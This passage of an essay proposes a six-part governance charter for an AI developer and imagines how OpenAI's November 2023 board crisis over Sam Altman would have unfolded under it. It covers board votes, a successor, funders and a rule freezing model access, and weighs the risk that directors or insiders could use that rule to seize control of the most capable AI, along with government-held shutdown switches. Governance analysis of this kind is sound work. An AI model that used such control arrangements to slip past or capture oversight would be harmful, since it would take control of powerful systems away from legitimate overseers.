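### A charter for the next crisis

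None of the three designs provides for a contested dismissal in any detail. A charter that did might contain these provisions:

1. **Board.** Nine directors, none of them employees, serve six-year terms, and three terms end every two years. Three outside bodies choose three directors each and must fill any vacancy within 60 days.
2. **Staff and counsel.** Twenty engineers and investigators and an outside law firm answer only to the board. They may read any record and interview any employee.
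3. **Successor.** A senior manager agrees in writing to run the project for six months if the board asks. The directors review their choice twice a year.
4. **Grounds for dismissal.** Five directors can suspend the chief executive for a week on written charges of misleading the board, disobeying it or obstructing its staff. After a hearing, five can make the dismissal final. Seven can dismiss the chief executive for any reason.
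5. **Funders.** They keep paying what they have promised for a year after a change of leader, and may not offer the staff jobs during that time.
6. **Computing.** A suspended chief executive loses access to the models. Existing services continue, but nobody can start a training run or copy a model without the consent of both the acting head and an outside custodian. These restrictions end after 30 days unless a court extends them.

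### November 2023 under the charter

Imagine that OpenAI had adopted this charter before 2023, with the same managers and the same rivals as in reality.

The first difference would have come months before the dismissal, when outside bodies would have had to fill that year's three vacancies within 60 days. Sutskever, as an employee, would not have had a vote. D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley would have needed the support of two more directors to suspend Altman, and might never have found it. A dismissal by a larger board is harder to reverse because it depends less on any one person, but it is also harder to start.

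Sutskever would presumably have taken his complaints to the board's investigators, and this is probably where the charter would have mattered most. Two of the main allegations were easy to check. OpenAI's lawyers could have said whether they had cleared a model to skip a safety board, and the records of the joint board with Microsoft should have shown which GPT-4 features it had approved. If the allegations were true, the directors would have had evidence to show Microsoft and the staff. If Altman had an innocent explanation, they would have heard it before acting.

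An inquiry would have been hard to keep secret. WilmerHale's later review took about three months, and even an inquiry limited to a few allegations might have taken two weeks. Altman would probably have heard about it within a day or two of the first interviews, which is what Sutskever wanted to avoid. The board could reduce the risk of a leak by having its investigators check a few of management's statements every month, so that one more interview would not alarm anyone.

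On Friday 17 November the directors would have suspended Altman instead of dismissing him, and given him written charges. Employees might have been more willing to wait for a hearing than to accept a dismissal. But the real crisis lasted only five days, so Altman could have run his entire campaign before the hearing. A shorter suspension would give a chief executive less time to organise, but also less time to answer the charges.

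Stated grounds would have helped the directors explain their decision to the staff, but would also have given Altman's lawyers something to attack. WilmerHale found that his conduct did not require his removal, and some directors might have agreed. The board could still have dismissed him without proving misconduct, but only with seven of nine votes. Without that option in the charter, directors could remove a leader only for misconduct they could prove, even when they had good reason to think that somebody else should run the project.

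The commitment to a successor would have mattered by the weekend. If the directors had asked Murati months earlier to promise six months as interim chief executive, she might have refused, and they could then have looked for somebody else without hundreds of employees in revolt. If she had agreed, she could still have changed her mind, because no court would force her to lead a company. Even in quiet times, a chief executive may treat a named successor as a rival and try to push them out.

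If a court had enforced the rule against hiring, the staff's threat to move to Microsoft would have been much weaker. Enforcement is doubtful, because California law sharply limits agreements that restrict where people can work. The funding rule covers only money that investors have already promised, so it could not have made Thrive go ahead with its purchase of the employees' shares, and the staff would still have had a financial reason to want Altman back.

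With a single AGI developer, no other developer could hire away the staff, as Microsoft offered to do in 2023, but the funders' promise to keep paying could be harder to enforce. The main funders might be governments, and a court would struggle to make the United States government pay for a project if the government disliked its new leader. A reserve large enough to pay the staff and keep essential services running for a year would be more reliable, though it would also let a misguided board ignore everyone for that long.

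The computing rule would probably have changed little in 2023, when the fight was over people and money. It could be decisive at a project where AI does most of the work. It is also the most dangerous provision, because a group of directors could use a false accusation to lock out the chief executive and take over the most capable AI in the world. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends planning for an attempt by people inside a government project to seize power, which might call for an emergency shutdown or even the army. Whoever writes the charter would have to assume that such people might be on the board.

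Several limits would make this kind of takeover harder. The directors should have no access to the models, and the custodian should answer to somebody else. The custodian could refuse consent to new work but not order any. If any founding government could use one of Forethought's shutdown switches alone, a single ally of the chief executive could halt the whole project. Bostrom suggests requiring several countries to act together, perhaps two-thirds of those with keys. That would protect the project from one angry government but would slow an emergency shutdown.

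The last difference would have come on Tuesday, when the two sides settled. Staggered terms cannot stop directors from resigning, as most of OpenAI's did, but under the charter the outside bodies would have chosen their replacements. Altman might have returned, but he and the investors could not have negotiated over who would supervise him. The charter would also protect a foolish board. If its members refused to leave, replacing a majority of them could take almost four years.

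Even together, these provisions might well have failed to keep Altman out. Suppose the dismissal could last only if the charges held up, the successor stayed, the funders kept paying and enough engineers kept working. If each condition independently had an 80% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all four would be about 41%. In practice, the conditions would affect one another. Strong evidence might have persuaded both the successor and the engineers to stay, while the successor's resignation could have caused the dismissal to collapse.

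The senior managers' response is the hardest to predict. They turned against the board before they had Microsoft's offer, so having no rival to join might not have changed their minds. A checked list of charges might have persuaded some of them, though Murati and Sutskever knew the evidence and still stopped supporting the board.
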